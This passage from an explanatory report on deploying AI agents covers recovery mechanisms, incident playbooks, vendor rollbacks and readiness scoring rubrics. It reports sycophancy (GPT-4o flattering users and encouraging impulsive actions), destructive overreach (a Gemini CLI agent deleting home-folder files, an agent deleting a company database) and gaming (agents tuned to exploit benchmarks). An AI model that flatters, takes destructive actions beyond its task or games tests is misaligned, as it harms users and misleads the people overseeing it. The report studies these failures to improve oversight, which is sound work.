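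### What users report about recovery

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examines public evidence of how recovery works outside the laboratory. It covers 50 systems: 26 coding-agent harnesses, 12 platforms for long-running agents and 12 research systems. It grades eight mechanisms in each system on a scale from no evidence to use in a real run. The search for evidence ended on 9 November 2026.

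Almost all of the 38 practical systems had at least one report of someone using a recovery mechanism on real work. Of the 128 reports, 19 describe full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, and 10 are unclear.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 | 13 partial, 13 failed |
| Trace logs | 25 | 7 | None failed |
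| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 | 9 failed |
| Retries and timeouts, sandboxing, and validation checks | 20, 12 and 7 | 3 in total | Mixed |
| Rollback of the agent's own changes | 15 | 1 | Mixed |
| Compensation of outside effects | 0 | 0 | None |

Users who tried to resume a session often had to delete stale lock files by hand, or found that the session had lost its settings. Rollback sometimes destroyed work that wasn't the agent's. A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes too. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but left those of its helper agents.

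Approval worked when a person interrupted an agent stuck in a loop. It failed when users had already given too much permission. For example, one Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" during a stuck installation, and the agent then deleted files across their home folders. Logs worked best because they helped people diagnose and repair the problem themselves.

Like the counts in incident collections, these numbers are not failure rates. Of the 128 reports, 98 rest only on issues posted to the code-hosting site GitHub, where people go to report problems. Each system also contributes at most one report per mechanism, so thousands of successes with a popular product would barely change the totals.

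The grading has weaknesses too. AI agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did the initial grading and gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. For 35 items, they agreed that someone had used the mechanism in real work but disagreed about the outcome. AI agents also settled the disagreements. Hapuarachchi, the only author, then checked every final label, but no second person graded the evidence independently. Hapuarachchi also co-authored RAC, one of the research systems in the sample, though the study's conclusions don't depend on RAC's grades.

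The difference between research and practice is a firmer finding because it depends less on who chooses to complain. The 12 research systems together offer 56 recovery guarantees, but the study found no evidence of any of them in real operation. None of the 38 practical systems compensates for an agent's effects on outside services, though two do the much narrower task of cleaning up after their own failed operations.

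The study doesn't test why the research has not been widely adopted, but the systems' limitations suggest several reasons. Atomix and Cordon are prototypes that date only from 2026. Every tool needs an accurate description of its effects, which is manageable for a refund agent with three tools but much harder for a coding agent that can run any command. Many outside services offer no way to reverse an action. Holding actions back can also stall an agent, since it can't use the result of a payment that hasn't happened yet. Developers of common harnesses have mostly chosen sandboxes, approval requests and local undo, which are easier to add to existing tools.

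### A recovery playbook

A recovery playbook is a written and rehearsed procedure for stopping, repairing and learning from a failure. It specifies in advance who can make each decision, so staff don't have to look for a manager while a faulty agent continues to make payments.

The earlier case of the mislabelled price shows how one might work. A new version of the order lookup tool goes live at 9:00 and reports the order total instead of the item's price. At 15:00 a clerk notices an $80 refund for a $42 kettle. By then, about 500 requests have arrived. If 30% of them concern orders with several items and the average overpayment is $38, the retailer has made 150 wrong refunds and overpaid $5,700. The times below are targets the retailer might set.

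| Step | What happens | Who decides | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The clerk reports the refund as an incident | Anyone on the staff, or an automatic alarm | 1 hour after the first error |
| Stop | Staff switch off refunds but leave order lookups running | The shift manager, without asking anyone | 5 minutes after the report |
| Preserve evidence | An engineer locks the traces and saves the current versions of the tools, prompt and rules | The engineer on duty | 15 minutes |
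| Revoke access | Staff cancel the agent's payment credential and any other credential it could have read | The security lead | 15 minutes |
| Find affected cases | Engineers search for runs that used the new tool on orders with several items, and compare them with payment records | The engineer on duty, with finance confirming the list | 2 hours |
| Restore | Engineers return to the old version of the lookup tool | The manager responsible for the agent | 3 hours |
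| Tell those affected | Customers get an explanation of what went wrong and what will happen next | The head of customer service, with legal advice | Same day |
| Correct | Staff recover the overpayments or write them off | The finance manager | 2 working days |
| Add a test | Developers add orders with several items to the release tests | The engineering lead | Before resuming |
| Resume | The agent restarts with 5% of requests, and clerks check every refund | The manager responsible for the agent, not the developer who fixed it | When the earlier steps are complete |

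The shift manager should be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval, because stopping it by mistake does little harm. In this incident, waiting an hour would produce about 25 more wrong payments, totalling $950.

The order of the steps has to allow for deadlines. At 15:00, about a dozen of the 150 wrong refunds are less than half an hour old, so a clerk may still be able to cancel them. Waiting two hours for the full list would be too late, so a clerk should start checking the latest refunds as soon as payments stop. The customers are still owed the correct amounts, and each corrected refund needs a new idempotency key because the amount has changed. Some laws also require companies to report certain incidents within a fixed time.

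Some failures call for a different order. If an agent is deleting data, staff should stop it before collecting evidence, and revoking its credentials may be the fastest way. In either case, they should save the evidence before restoring anything, because restoration may overwrite it.

### Rehearsing the playbook

Until someone has tried a playbook, most of its steps are guesses. The retailer can rehearse it on a copy of the system with a dummy payment account. One person plants a fault without telling the rest of the team, and another records when each step starts and finishes. Announcing the fault would leave the retailer's main weakness, detection, untested. In the incident above, detection took six hours against a target of one.

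The five kinds of fault in Mohammadi and colleagues' tests make a good starting list for these exercises:

- The action fails before it takes effect.
- It takes effect, but the confirmation never arrives.
- The compensating action fails.
- The same request arrives twice.
- The service takes too long to answer.

Staff should practise most for a lost confirmation, because they have to find out what happened before they can choose a repair. They should sometimes hold the exercise while the usual decision-maker is away, to check that a deputy has the authority and the passwords.

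Backups need a separate test in which staff restore one to an empty system and confirm that the application works. They should record how long this takes and how old the restored data is. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup to work from after the deletion. Railway initially indicated that it could not recover the lost data, but three days after the deletion, on 27 April, PocketOS learned that it had. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays deleting both data and backups.

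A late recovery creates extra work. PocketOS had been rebuilding bookings by hand before its data was recovered, so somebody presumably had to merge those records with the recovered ones without duplicating any. A rehearsal could include this step by adding a few new orders between the simulated deletion and the restoration.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic reversed faulty updates

Some of the most detailed public accounts of recovery concern AI products that got worse after a change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

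According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its standing instructions, which reduced the problem quickly, and on Monday they began a full return to the previous version. The return took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old version first and paying users later on Tuesday.

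Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision, and has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

Anthropic had a harder problem to diagnose that summer, when three overlapping infrastructure faults made its Claude models' answers worse. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by the company, one fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes another decline, in spring 2026, to three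 changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) | 30 |
| Wrong characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likely words discarded | 25 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 10 and 18 |
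| Claude Code set to reason less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Most of this time seems to have gone on noticing the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do, since OpenAI's full rollback took only a day. OpenAI's fault was also easier to notice because the update went to everyone and changed the model's manner in nearly any conversation. Anthropic's server fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

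Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes.

Going back to an earlier version can be safer than repairing the new one, because old code may contain protections that nobody remembers. The discarded words came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until Anthropic's engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause. Anthropic later reversed the change for the Sonnet 4 model too, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

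The 2026 case suggests that detection remained a weakness. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on its live systems. Yet its tests and its staff's use of Claude Code again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The two cases are not entirely comparable, because the new faults were in the product around the model and two unrelated experiments made one of them harder to see. Anthropic eventually removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and found that the limit on answer length lowered one test score by 3%. It now plans to run broad tests on every change to those instructions, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

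Communication was slower than the repairs in some cases. OpenAI published its full account on 2 May 2025, about a week after the release. In September 2025, Anthropic posted notices on a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), while it was still investigating, and published a full explanation on 17 September. Anthropic's 2026 response drew more criticism. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just an explanation several weeks later. The article slightly overstates the problem when it describes seven weeks of silent decline, because Anthropic had told users inside the product about the lower reasoning setting, but the company did not explain all three problems until after the last fix.

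Rollback could not undo the effects users had already experienced. People may have acted on GPT-4o's flattery, and programmers may have kept poor code. Anthropic reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers on 23 April 2026, which compensated for some wasted usage but not for lost time.

A retailer that depends on a vendor's model has less control over rolling back to an earlier version. It can keep old versions of its own prompt, harness and tools, but it can return to an earlier model only while the vendor still offers it. Before switching to a new model, the retailer should therefore find out how long the old one will remain available.

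## How is readiness tested and scored?

MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, asked its members which evaluations they would need before launching an agent that can place orders or issue refunds. There is still no standard answer. Several groups have published rubrics that turn evidence about a system into a score, a level or a release decision. These rubrics assess different things and accept different evidence, so an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

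### Google's ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests in four sections of seven. It gives more credit for stronger evidence, and it prevents a strong area from making up for a weak one. Some later rubrics share both features.

| Section | Two of its tests |
|---|---|
| Data | Inputs fall within expected ranges; the data has suitable privacy controls |
| Model development | Quality is good enough for every important group of cases; a simpler model would not do better |
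| Infrastructure | New models go through a canary release; staff can quickly return to an earlier model |
| Monitoring | Inputs have the same values in training and in live use; prediction quality has not fallen |

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the results, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest section total, so a team with section totals of 6, 5, 4 and 1 scores 1. A score of zero indicates a research project, a score above 3 suits mission-critical systems, and a score above 5 is exceptional. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they considered all four sections essential. They acknowledge that work on any other section leaves the score unchanged and may feel unrewarded.

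They then interviewed 36 Google teams. No single test was used by more than 80% of them. One team discovered that a thousand-line file preparing its model's inputs had no tests. Another realised it had no way to notice if its worldwide service started making poor predictions in a single country.

Teams tended to run the tests that their tools made easy. Canary releases were common, mostly because the release software supported them. One team without that support found its only attempt so painful that it vowed never to try again. But few teams checked whether inputs had the same values in training and in live use, although mismatches had caused production problems for many teams.

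The rubric fits the refund agent poorly. Breck and colleagues wrote it mainly for companies that continuously train their own models, but the retailer uses a vendor's model. None of the 28 tests covers a payment limit or an agent's permissions.

### Rating an agent for one task

The MLCommons ladder rates an agent product separately for each task. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani et al., 2025) defines its levels, from R0 to R5, and the table applies them to refunds.

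| Level | What it would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| R0: Research grade | Results on research benchmarks suggest that agents may be able to handle refunds |
| R1: Capable | It handles ordinary requests correctly |
| R2: Bounded | It does nothing outside its job, such as closing accounts |
| R3: Confidential, controlled and robust | It protects customers' data, gets consent for serious actions and copes with payment timeouts |
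| R4: Secure | It resists hostile messages |
| R5: Reliable | It behaves predictably and can explain its actions |

MLCommons intends to build the tests for each level only after at least one agent has passed the level below. This saves effort, since nobody needs to know how secure an agent is if it can't do the job. Research benchmarks serve only as a first filter. A low score is good evidence that an agent can't do a task, but a high score may just mean that the agent exploited the benchmark's structure.

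MLCommons illustrates this with invented agents for managing a small shop's stock. InventoryAI's developers tuned it to the research benchmark, so it scores 95% on that benchmark but only 54% on the test for R1. BodegaBot scores 90% for R1 and 95% for R2 but 23% for robustness, so it is not eligible for the security tests.

Real results exist only for R0. McGregor and colleagues measured the share of airline booking, retail order and phone support tasks that agents completed four times in a row. No agent did well enough to justify building an R1 test, though agents may have come close on a fourth task, running a vending machine. Agents have improved since December 2025, but the ladder appears not to have been updated, so it cannot yet rate a refund agent.

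The order of the levels also suits benchmark builders better than the retailer. Customers can send hostile messages from the first day, so a public refund agent needs R4 security before launch, however well it performs at R1.

### Rating one release

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) assesses how well developers have built an agent's safeguards. It rates one released version of the agent from 0 to 7 stripes. The four-step assessment covers 40 capabilities, such as stopping runs that go on too long and controlling actions with real consequences.

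1. Judges rate each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong).
2. Software gives each rating a credit for the strength of its evidence, and multiplies the two: c = (r ÷ 3) × e, where r is the rating and e is the credit.
3. The overall score is a weighted average, S = 100 × Σwc ÷ Σw. The weight w is 3, 2 or 1, depending on how much harm a weakness could do. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe.
4. Release gates, which are conditions that no other score can offset, may then lower the result.

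| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that runs can't show) |
| The developer's own runs | 0.85 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests, or independent tests | 1.00 |

The score can rank a safeguard that is only documented above one that is visible in the code. A strong payment limit that exists only in the documentation earns 1 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate limit visible in the code earns ⅔ × 0.70, or about 0.47. The gates partly correct for this. An agent stays at 0 stripes if it lacks basics such as a documented purpose, and at 1 if a key safeguard is less than adequate. It can't rise above 2 until someone has demonstrated the safeguards in actual runs, and reaching 7 requires independent tests.

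Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agent repositories, using only their code and documentation. Seventeen releases got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges, all Claude models, had not seen the relevant files. The judges saw a median of 11 files per agent, while the median agent had more than 130. No agent could get more than two stripes without evidence from runs, so the low levels don't show that the agents were poor.

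When a second panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In a separate comparison, the panel changed and the selection of files usually did too. Only 11 of those 22 levels stayed the same, which is no better than chance. Since a new panel alone rarely changed a level, the selection of files was probably the main reason more levels changed in the second comparison.

Levels also depended heavily on where the team set the gates. Lowering the safety gate from a rating of 2 to 1 would have changed 13 of the 30 levels, whereas random changes to the weights and credits never changed more than one level. The team set these thresholds by its own judgement and revised some rules after seeing the first results. AgentStripes is therefore more useful as a list of missing safeguards than as a grade. In three releases, for instance, the only inadequate safeguard was one the software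 offered but left switched off.

### Combining scores

Suppose reviewers give the refund agent 95 for performance, 90 for traceability and 90 for enforced rules. They give it 20 for recovery because nobody has rehearsed reversing a mistaken refund. The overall result depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Result | If performance rises to 100 | If recovery rises to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 74 | 75 | 84 |
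| Geometric mean: (95 × 90 × 90 × 20)^¼ | 63 | 63 | 82 |
| Minimum | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Gate: recovery must be at least 50 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The average score of 74 looks respectable, even though the retailer would struggle to undo a bad day's refunds. The minimum score of 20 makes that problem obvious, but an agent that scored 20 in all four areas would have the same minimum. The geometric mean falls between the average and the minimum. Because it multiplies the scores together, one low score lowers it more than it lowers the average.

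*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) scores agents with CLEAR, a weighted average of cost, latency, efficacy, assurance (safety and policy compliance) and reliability. Measuring more than accuracy has clear benefits, since the most accurate of the six agents Mehta tested succeeded on 74.1% of tasks at $5.12 per task, while another succeeded on 68.7% at $0.31. But CLEAR scales cost and latency between the best and worst agents in the comparison, so an agent's score can change when another agent is added.

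The ProofAgent Index combines four scores in a geometric mean, weighted equally by default. They cover the agent's behaviour in tests, its context (instructions, tool descriptions and reference material), its compliance with applicable rules, and the organisation's control over it. In Bousetouane's trial, an agent needed 65 for release with caveats and 85 to count as ready. Some faults, such as a prohibited use or missing compliance evidence, capped the score at 64.

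By that standard, the refund agent's score of 63 would be too low for release. But raising recovery from 20 to 24 would lift the total to about 65.5, enough to pass with caveats, even though the retailer would hardly be better prepared. A geometric mean reduces how much strong areas can make up for weak ones but does not prevent it, so the index also needs the cap.

A gate is better for deciding whether an agent is ready, and a score is better for tracking its progress. Bousetouane's software reports the score both before and after the cap, because a blocked agent's capped score may stay at 64 while the agent improves.

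### How ProofAgent was tested

Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the tool. The trial covered 12 set-ups, one for every combination of two fields (healthcare and finance), three models and two contexts (one weak, one well prepared). ProofAgent's software tested each set-up over 25 turns to calculate its index, then over 10 different turns to decide whether it passed or failed.

Four set-ups passed and eight failed. The passing set-up scored higher on the index in 31 of the 32 pass-fail pairs and tied in the other. This gives an AUC of 0.98, the chance that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half.

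The same company's software generated both sets of tests, which weakens the result. In the published scores, behaviour alone also perfectly separates the set-ups that passed from those that failed, since every one that passed scored at least 96 for behaviour and every one that failed scored about 52 or less. Bousetouane reports an AUC of only 0.80 for behaviour alone, which doesn't match those scores. The cap changed none of the 12 totals. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the context, compliance and governance scores, or the cap, improve the prediction.

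A larger test of 10,000 turns is more informative about how to build agents. The strongest model failed 49% of the deliberately difficult turns when given the weak context, while a mid-sized model given the good context failed 0.5%. This supports judging the whole system, but the models were older versions of Meta's Llama and the tests again came from ProofAgent's software.

### From documents to live trials

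Under any scoring rule, a rating is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The table lists evidence for the refund agent, roughly from weaker to stronger.

| Evidence | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The design document states a $100 limit | The software may not enforce it |
| Code and settings | The payment tool rejects larger amounts | Someone may switch the check off in production |
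| Test runs | The agent handles a fresh sample of last year's requests | The tools all work normally |
| Fault injection | Testers make the payment service time out | Covers only the faults that testers thought of |
| Shadow running | The agent decides today's requests, but only the staff's decisions take effect | Customers and staff don't react to the agent |
| Live trial | The agent pays a random share of customers | Mistakes affect real people, and rare failures may not appear |

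Independent testers can strengthen the evidence at any of these stages. Naik and colleagues give equal credit to an assessor's own tests and a third party's, because who runs a test doesn't determine how thorough it is. ProofAgent's trial shows why independence still matters, since nobody outside the company chose the tests.

#### Fault injection

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. For example, if testers make the payment service lose a confirmation, the agent passes only if it pays the customer exactly once and sends an accurate message.

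Naik and colleagues specify what such tests should include:

- At least ten tool errors, timeouts and garbled results, after which the agent must tell the user what it did and did not do. A log entry alone is not enough.
- At least 20 hidden hostile instructions from a published collection that the developer has not seen.
- Tasks that would never end by themselves, each of which the configured limit must stop.
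- For agents that run code, at least ten programs that try to read secrets, write files outside the workspace or open a network connection.

Testers repeat every case at least five times, and a single failure counts against the agent. Given the 3/n bound, so few cases provide little information about the failure rate in ordinary traffic, but they show whether the agent can handle faults that rarely appear in an ordinary test. Naik and colleagues have not yet tested any agent on the full set.

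#### Shadow running

In shadow running, a system works on live inputs without its decisions affecting anyone. This can reveal differences between old test data and current use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two tests of Google's mammography system. In the first, on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, the system found more cancers than the first human reader, with a similar rate of false alarms. In the second, it ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without influencing care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold at which the system flagged a case.

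If the retailer tries shadow running and the agent's recommendation differs from the staff's decision, a third person should check the case, because the staff may be wrong. But shadow running can't show how people react to the agent. Clerks might check less carefully once they know what it has recommended.

#### What a randomised trial adds

The MASAI trial in Sweden measured how radiologists and AI worked together in breast cancer screening, not just how accurate the software was. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low- and intermediate-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and it also helped radiologists interpret the images, according to *AI software as a third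 reader in breast cancer screening*.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the screening method is the most likely cause of any difference too large to be due to chance. In a before-and-after comparison, a difference could instead come from a change in the patients or the equipment.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, summarises results in which radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and false positives did not rise significantly.

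Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include some that radiologists missed. They resemble silent failures because the original result looked normal. The final results, published in January 2026, showed 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

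These outcomes depended on what radiologists did with the software's advice and on diagnoses made much later, so neither shadow running nor a benchmark could have measured them.

Trials this large are expensive and can still leave doubt. An early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

The retailer has an easier task because refund errors are more common than cancers and are discovered sooner. It could randomly assign requests to the agent or to staff, then compare wrong payments, complaints and repeat contacts. If staff mishandle 1% of requests and the agent 1.2%, the trial would need about 43,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about six weeks of the retailer's traffic. Before the trial, the retailer would need the caps and rehearsed recovery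 procedures that limit the harm from a bad agent.

### Turning test results into a release decision

Few companies want an agent to handle everything alone, so they need to test the combination of agent and reviewers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for systems in which staff review the cases where the agent is least confident. The reliability of the whole system is

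R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that skip review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. If the refund agent handles 80% of requests alone and gets 98% of them right, and clerks get 90% of the others right, R is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 96.4%.

The method uses half of the test cases to choose a confidence threshold, then tests that fixed threshold on the other half. The system passes only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability meets the target. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, a company that provides AI data and evaluations, tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 medical-record cases from CliniCARE-Bench. GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was 76.2%, above the 76% target, but it failed because its lower bound was about 72.5%.

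GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%) but needed different amounts of human review. To meet the target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. Such gaps can come partly from how finely a system states its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no usable threshold met the target, so people would have had to review every case.

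The method's main weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but earlier evidence on approval requests suggests that people can do much worse. They report that Claude Opus 5, with 22.4% of its cases under review, would need reviewers to be right at least 69% of the time to pass. The retailer could measure its clerks' accuracy and compare it with the minimum needed for refunds. It would also need a far higher target than 76%.

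### Do scores encourage box-ticking?

When a product's launch depends on its score, developers have a reason to improve the score instead of the product. Naik and colleagues note, for example, that a developer could set a step limit so high that it never stops anything, add an approval request that is granted by default, or document safeguards that don't exist.

In Naik and colleagues' own trial, 20 of the 22 releases that passed the gate for basics relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. Requiring evidence from code for the safety gate and most of the basics would have changed 12 of the 30 levels. They plan to adopt that rule in the next version.

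The best counterargument comes from interviews at Google, where questions about each test led even experienced teams to find real gaps. One speech-recognition team was confident its system could not be biased because it processed only sound waves. When the interviewers asked whether it worked well for speakers of African American English, the team realised it had not considered this. Another team began testing its input code after the interview made the danger clear.

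In these cases the benefit came from someone asking specific questions and expecting evidence, which the retailer could do without a total score. Demonstrations are harder to fake than documents, so a reviewer might watch the team reverse ten test refunds instead of asking whether it has a recovery plan. Keeping some test cases secret and replacing them regularly also makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

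### Does a high score mean fewer incidents?

No published evidence shows that systems with higher scores on any of these rubrics go on to have fewer incidents, though the rubrics' developers have compared the scores with things other than incidents.

| Rubric | What the developers compared its results with |
|---|---|
| ML Test Score | Their general impressions of systems at Google |
| MLCommons ladder | Nothing yet, since no real agent has a level above R0 |
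| AgentStripes | Repeat assessments of the same repositories |
| ProofAgent Index | Further tests from the same software |
| CLEAR | Readiness ratings from 15 practitioners |
| READY | New cases from the same benchmark, with assumed reviewers |

Mehta compared CLEAR scores with the opinions of 15 practitioners, who all led AI deployments at companies, on how ready the agents were for production. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those opinions, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. Mehta writes that CLEAR predicts "production success", but none of the agents went into production as part of the study. If the practitioners saw the same cost and reliability figures that make up the score, some of the agreement came from that overlap.

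Mehta also doesn't specify what each data point in the correlation represents, and the six agents alone would be too few to give the reported significance levels. The study is reasonable evidence that practitioners care about more than accuracy, but not that CLEAR can predict failures.

To test whether a rubric predicts incidents, researchers would need to score many systems before release and count their failures afterwards. Naik and colleagues have proposed part of such a study, which would check whether agents with higher scores fail less often when tools break, and whether agents that the safety gate holds back violate more rules under attack. Until that study is done, they write, any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures "would be unsupported".

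A study of real incidents would be harder because serious incidents are rare and an AgentStripes level lapses with every new release, so each score covers only a short period of use. Companies with good monitoring may also record more incidents because they notice more of them, which could make the best-prepared systems look the worst. Researchers could reduce this bias by checking a random sample of runs from every system in the same way, instead of relying on each company's own count.

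## What do companies and laws require before and after release?

Most companies decide for themselves when an agent is ready, because AI laws mainly cover large model developers and certain sensitive uses. A refund agent falls largely outside these laws.

### How companies run agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that already had real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

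Most of these teams dealt with unreliable agents by restricting them. In the survey, 68% of agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and six let their agents read data but not change it. One such agent diagnoses outages and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. About half the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before they reach customers.

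Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and instead tested their systems through user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Some had good reasons for not having one. A team whose agent processes insurance claims finds out about some errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Another team builds agents with different tools and local dialects for each client, so a single benchmark would not suit all of them.

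The paper's survey results suggest that 74% of deployed agents used at least some human evaluation. The summary says these agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which method was primary. About half also used a model as a judge.

The percentages come from few answers because every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps and 31 answered the one about evaluation. The margins of error would be about 12 and 15 percentage points even if the sample had been random, but Pan and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and events for agent developers. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also left out abandoned projects, so their results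 can't show that short runs made the surviving agents succeed.

Estimates of how many organisations use agents in production vary even more. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) collects survey figures ranging from 2% (Capgemini, counting only use at scale) to 57% (LangChain). Much of the gap comes from different definitions of production. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, cited in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

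### Has autonomy grown since then?

Newer data suggests that the longest coding runs have become much longer, while typical runs have not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in 1,000 runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat.

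Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from new users. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The interruptions are evidence that users watch to some extent, but not that they would catch a dangerous action.

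*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in OpenAI's Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. An automated classifier estimated these times. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Most of the authors work for OpenAI or were paid by it.

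Outside coding, people still seem to check most of what agents do. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace, which found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls made through its programming interface involved a person in some way, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. But Claude classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering. Only a few percent were for customer service, so Anthropic's figures are weak evidence about refund agents.

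None of these sources includes Pan and colleagues' question about steps. A long run also isn't necessarily risky, since an agent can spend 45 minutes testing code in a sandbox, while a riskier action, such as issuing a refund, can take seconds.

### What developers disclose

Companies that buy an agent can often find out what it can do but not how its developer tested it for safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%) covering the eight facts about safety, evaluation and social impact, compared with 17% of entries overall.

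| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A system card (a report on tests and safeguards) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents disclosed the least, with 66% of their safety entries empty. They tended to offer compliance certificates instead. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lists several certificates and a test by an outside security firm, but the team found no published method or results for that test.

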